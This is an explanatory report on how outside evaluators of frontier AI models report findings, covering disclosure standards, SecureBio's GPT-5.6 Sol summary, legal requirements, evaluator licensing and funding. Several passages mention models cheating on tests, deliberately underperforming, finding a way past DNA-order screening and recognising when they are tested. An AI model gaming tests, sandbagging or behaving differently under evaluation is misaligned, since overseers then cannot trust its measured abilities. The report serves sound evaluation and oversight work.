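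SecureBio says it follows these practices in every model assessment. But it is currently reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report for the company and can't publish its review without Anthropic's approval, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. SecureBio may not count a chapter review as a model assessment, but someone who had read only its principles would expect it to control the review's text.

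AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator can get access. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed tests, but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them, were at most partly independent. They describe a similar division of work in a 2025 exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself. An evaluator in that position may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out, even if its questions are excellent.

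### What developers and governments recommend

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on how evaluators run a test. OpenAI wants each report to state whether the evaluation is meant to show that a model has an ability, that its safeguards resist attack, or that it outperforms another model. The report should also describe the scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, and the time, computing power and number of attempts allowed. It should explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

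These details can change a result considerably. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR discounted successes that involved cheating. In a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, increasing the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose that an attempt at a cyberattack costs $20 and a model succeeds 2% of the time. The expected cost is then

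$20 / 0.02 = $1,000

per success. A 2% success rate may sound reassuring, but many criminals could afford $1,000.

One of OpenAI's requests also serves its own interests. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding software, because customers are likely to use them that way. This is sensible for measuring what an OpenAI model can do. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models, which could favour models designed to work with it.

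The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes its members' practices and says it is not prescribing a standard. Members use outsiders to check the members' own work, to test models by other methods, or to supply expertise they lack. The Forum recommends clear documentation and openness about limitations, but would give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". It would even let a developer's own staff do some of the open-ended testing, if they are independent enough of the teams that normally assess risk.

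Canada's industry department, ISED, has also published guidance. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflicts of interest, and to include a confidence interval with almost every result. ISED suggests sharing more sensitive details with governments and other trusted bodies than with the public, and giving developers what they need to fix weaknesses.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automatically graded tests. The Network warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the questions used for the final score, because the score will be too high. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. If a test is short, this leaves too few questions for a precise score. With 100 questions, only about 25 would remain,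 and a score of 60% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The Network accepts that the right split depends on the number of questions.

| Standard or guidance | Funding and conflicts | Evaluator's access | Version tested | Method | Uncertainty | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Not covered | Not covered | Exact version and active safeguards | Questions, grading and ways of drawing out ability | Measure of uncertainty and number of runs | A third party sees dangerous details and makes a statement |
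| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Disclosed, and no payment that depends on results | Dates, and any shortfall | Configurations | Tests, tools and settings | Not listed | Effect on conclusions, and no removal of unfavourable findings |
| Playbook by OpenAI | Not covered | Not covered | Model, settings, tools and safeguards | Purpose, budget, scaffold and checks for five problems | Limits of the result | Allowed for security or confidentiality |
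| Frontier Model Forum | Left for future work | Minimum necessary | A representative version | Clear documentation | Limitations and uncertainties | Not covered |
| ISED | Relationship with developer, and conflicts | Not covered | Version and settings | As much as is safe | Confidence intervals | Dangerous details and some test items withheld |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not covered | Not covered | Version, provider, settings and safeguards | A record of each adjustment | Standard errors or intervals | Questions or answers may stay private |

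OpenAI asks for more detail than most about budgets and scaffolds, including some that can make its own models look more dangerous. But neither OpenAI nor the Forum asks for disclosure of who paid for the evaluation or who could change the report's text. Neither do STREAM and the Network's guidance, though their purpose is narrower. The omission is more serious in OpenAI's playbook because the playbook is meant to explain what makes an outside evaluation trustworthy.

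### SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is a public summary of a longer report. SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology and said it aimed to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines. The table compares the summary with SecureBio's account of AEF-1.

| What SecureBio promises to disclose or ensure | What the summary contains | Result |
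|---|---|---|
| Configurations tested | A version representative of the launch model, and one without learned refusals, both with OpenAI's content filters off | Met |
| Dates of access | None | Missing |
| A warning if access was insufficient | No warning | Unclear |
| Funding, or lack of it | Nothing | Missing |
| Other conflicts of interest | Nothing | Missing |
| Control over methods | SecureBio kept control, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance | Met |
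| Control over analysis and writing | Nothing | Missing |
| Tests, tools and settings | Names of the tests and some settings | Partly met |
| Results | Scores for some tests, and only rankings for others | Partly met |
| Redactions and their effect | Nothing | Missing |

These gaps don't show that SecureBio broke the standard, because the summary refers readers to the full report for its methods and all its scores. But many people will read only the summary, and SecureBio could have disclosed its funding there in one sentence.

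The summary does better at reporting bad news, which the table doesn't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. The version without learned refusals also found a way past a commercial system that screens orders for dangerous DNA, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

SecureBio published much more detail about its earlier test of GPT-5.5. It had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours questioning the model. It also warned that it had not systematically tried to get around the safeguards.

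### How a weak test can satisfy a checklist

The GPT-5.5 report also shows how a report can satisfy a checklist and still mislead. It gives the model's score on a virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, which would satisfy an item asking for a measure of uncertainty. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, and the 0.3 probably reflects only the small differences between runs on the same questions. But the test has 322 questions, and a different 322 would have given a different score. By the formula used earlier, that margin is

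1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 points either way, 18 times as large. Both figures can be correct, since one describes this set of questions and the other describes virology questions like them. Readers who want to know how much virology the model knows need the larger one.

A developer could also satisfy every reporting item with a bad test, by disclosing that it asked ten easy questions, naming the graders and giving the wide margin of error. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming of this kind, and UK AISI lists the flexibility of report templates as an open question.

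A checklist is still useful here, because an expert who reads that a test had only ten questions can see that it is weak. A grade alone, such as "22 out of 23", hides that detail. It also hides which item is missing, and leaving out the version tested is worse than making no predictions.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information, but have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

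Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The public may get only a summary. The Network notes that the code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that models' ability to tell a test from ordinary use could undermine the assessments required under both. Even if a developer discloses everything the law requires about a test, the results could be unreliable because the model recognised that it was being tested.

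Starting in January 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. But a compliance audit can find that a company followed its safety rules even if those rules were too weak. The law's effect will also depend on enforcement, as it did with New York City's law on hiring software.

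### AVERI's four assurance levels

A reporting standard covers what a report should contain, but not how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage, who heads AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe that depth. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

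The first level matches the best practice of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for leading developers. They recommend the second level, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. Auditors can't yet reach the third or fourth level. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

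The levels grade an audit rather than the organisation that did it, so one evaluator could work at different levels for different clients. Some audits are hard to classify because they have features of more than one level. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered much of the company's research and drew on a great deal of internal data, which fits the second level. But METR relied on Anthropic's own measurements of its unreleased models' scores, which is more typical of the first.

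Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Under this rule, the British finding about GPT-5.5's safeguards would have expired when OpenAI changed them. OpenAI would then have needed a new test before anyone could call the new safeguards independently checked.

### Licensing evaluators

Several governments now plan to approve evaluators in advance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines the most popular model, the independent verification organisation. This would be a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. A separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualify and check that they still do.

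| Law or proposal | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813, passed September 2026 | Lets organisations apply for state approval, but doesn't require developers to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five organisations |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have CAISI, the US testing centre, license most evaluators |
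| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Would require assessments of large developers every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department |

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version, use and setting. The same model might need outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. A favourable finding about one use should not be presented as a general endorsement of the company or its products. HireVue presented its audit as such an endorsement.

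Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the US. It could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) had already proposed a similar role for a European body, which would vet evaluators, review them periodically and audit their methods and results.

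The main danger is capture, in which the industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. Few people have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. If a licence required experience inside a leading company, those companies could influence who qualified by choosing whom to let in. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would help, but they would also shrink the pool of experts.

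Kalkar and colleagues think capture has already begun, because embedding evaluators inside companies is becoming the norm and the companies set the terms. Two of the paper's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, which carries out evaluations, so they have an interest in who gets this work. Still, the negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI support their claim that companies set the terms.

Giving licensing to government would reduce the industry's control, but evaluators that needed a government licence might hesitate to embarrass the administration. CAISI, which the federal draft would put in charge, has since stopped publishing its own research and moved closer to the White House.

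### Who should pay

METR refuses developers' money to avoid financial pressure. SecureBio does the same for some of its work and asks companies to cover its costs for the rest. An evaluator that refuses payment has no fee to lose, but it needs donors, and there may not be enough of them to pay for regular audits of every leading developer.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so a company that disliked a report could not punish the evaluator by withholding its fee. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. If the Forum also decided who received grants, developers as a group could still favour lenient evaluators.

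A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues discuss doing this through an intermediary that collects money from companies and distributes it to qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 systems are flawed. Suppose that half of all evaluators are strict and catch 70% of flawed systems, while the other half are lenient and catch 30%. Both kinds wrongly flag 10% of sound systems. If every developer picks a lenient evaluator, 140 flawed systems and 720 sound ones get favourable reports. If an intermediary assigns evaluators at random, the number of flawed systems with favourable reports falls to 100.

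| Who evaluates | Flawed systems with a favourable report | Chance of a flaw, given a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient evaluators, chosen by developers | 140 | 16% |
| Evaluators assigned at random | 100 | 12% |
| Strict evaluators only | 60 | 8% |

Random assignment could help more over time, because lenient evaluators would no longer win extra business and the oversight body could remove the worst of them. But it can work only if developers must accept the evaluator they are assigned. As long as access is voluntary, a company can turn away a strict evaluator, no matter who pays.

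### Scoring evaluators on their record

Nobody appears to publish scores for AI evaluators based on how well their findings held up. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors. In November, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that the bodies that would accredit evaluators and settle disputes were still at an early stage.

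Existing ratings grade developers rather than evaluators. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its commitment to have third parties repeat its evaluations. The framework promised outside testing only if OpenAI considered it necessary, and "when available and feasible". Such ratings help readers judge a sponsor's promises, but not whether evaluators such as METR or SecureBio are usually right.

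To earn a meaningful score, an evaluator would have to make predictions that the public could later check. "There is a 20% chance that someone will publish a universal jailbreak for this version within 60 days" can be scored, while "The safeguards are robust" is too vague. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

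Suppose that evaluators make this prediction for ten models, and someone publishes a jailbreak for two of them. An evaluator that said 20% each time scores

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

An evaluator that said 50% every time scores 0.25. One that always gave a reassuring 2% scores about 0.19, because the two cases it got wrong carry a heavy penalty.

A good score would take years to establish. METR lists only 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 15 models a 5% chance of a serious incident, and none occurs. The chance of that result is 46% if the true risk was 5% and 21% if it was 10%, so it would be weak evidence of whether the evaluator had underestimated the risk by half. It would be almost no evidence about catastrophes, which should be much rarer. Scores would therefore have to be based on more frequent outcomes, such as jailbreaks, results on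 new public tests, or agreement with a second evaluator.

If developers blocked reports they disliked, they would also distort an evaluator's track record, because the public could score the evaluator only on the reports they allowed. If its contract permitted, an evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of each prediction before testing ended and revealing the prediction later. It would also need to specify which version of the AI system each prediction covered. Otherwise, a warning that led the developer to fix a flaw would look like a false alarm.

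Evaluators already make some predictions that come close to this. In its November assessment, METR judged that no major obstacle was likely to stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. Readers can compare that judgment with Anthropic's public models in late 2027, but no one can score it unless METR attaches a probability and defines "major obstacle."
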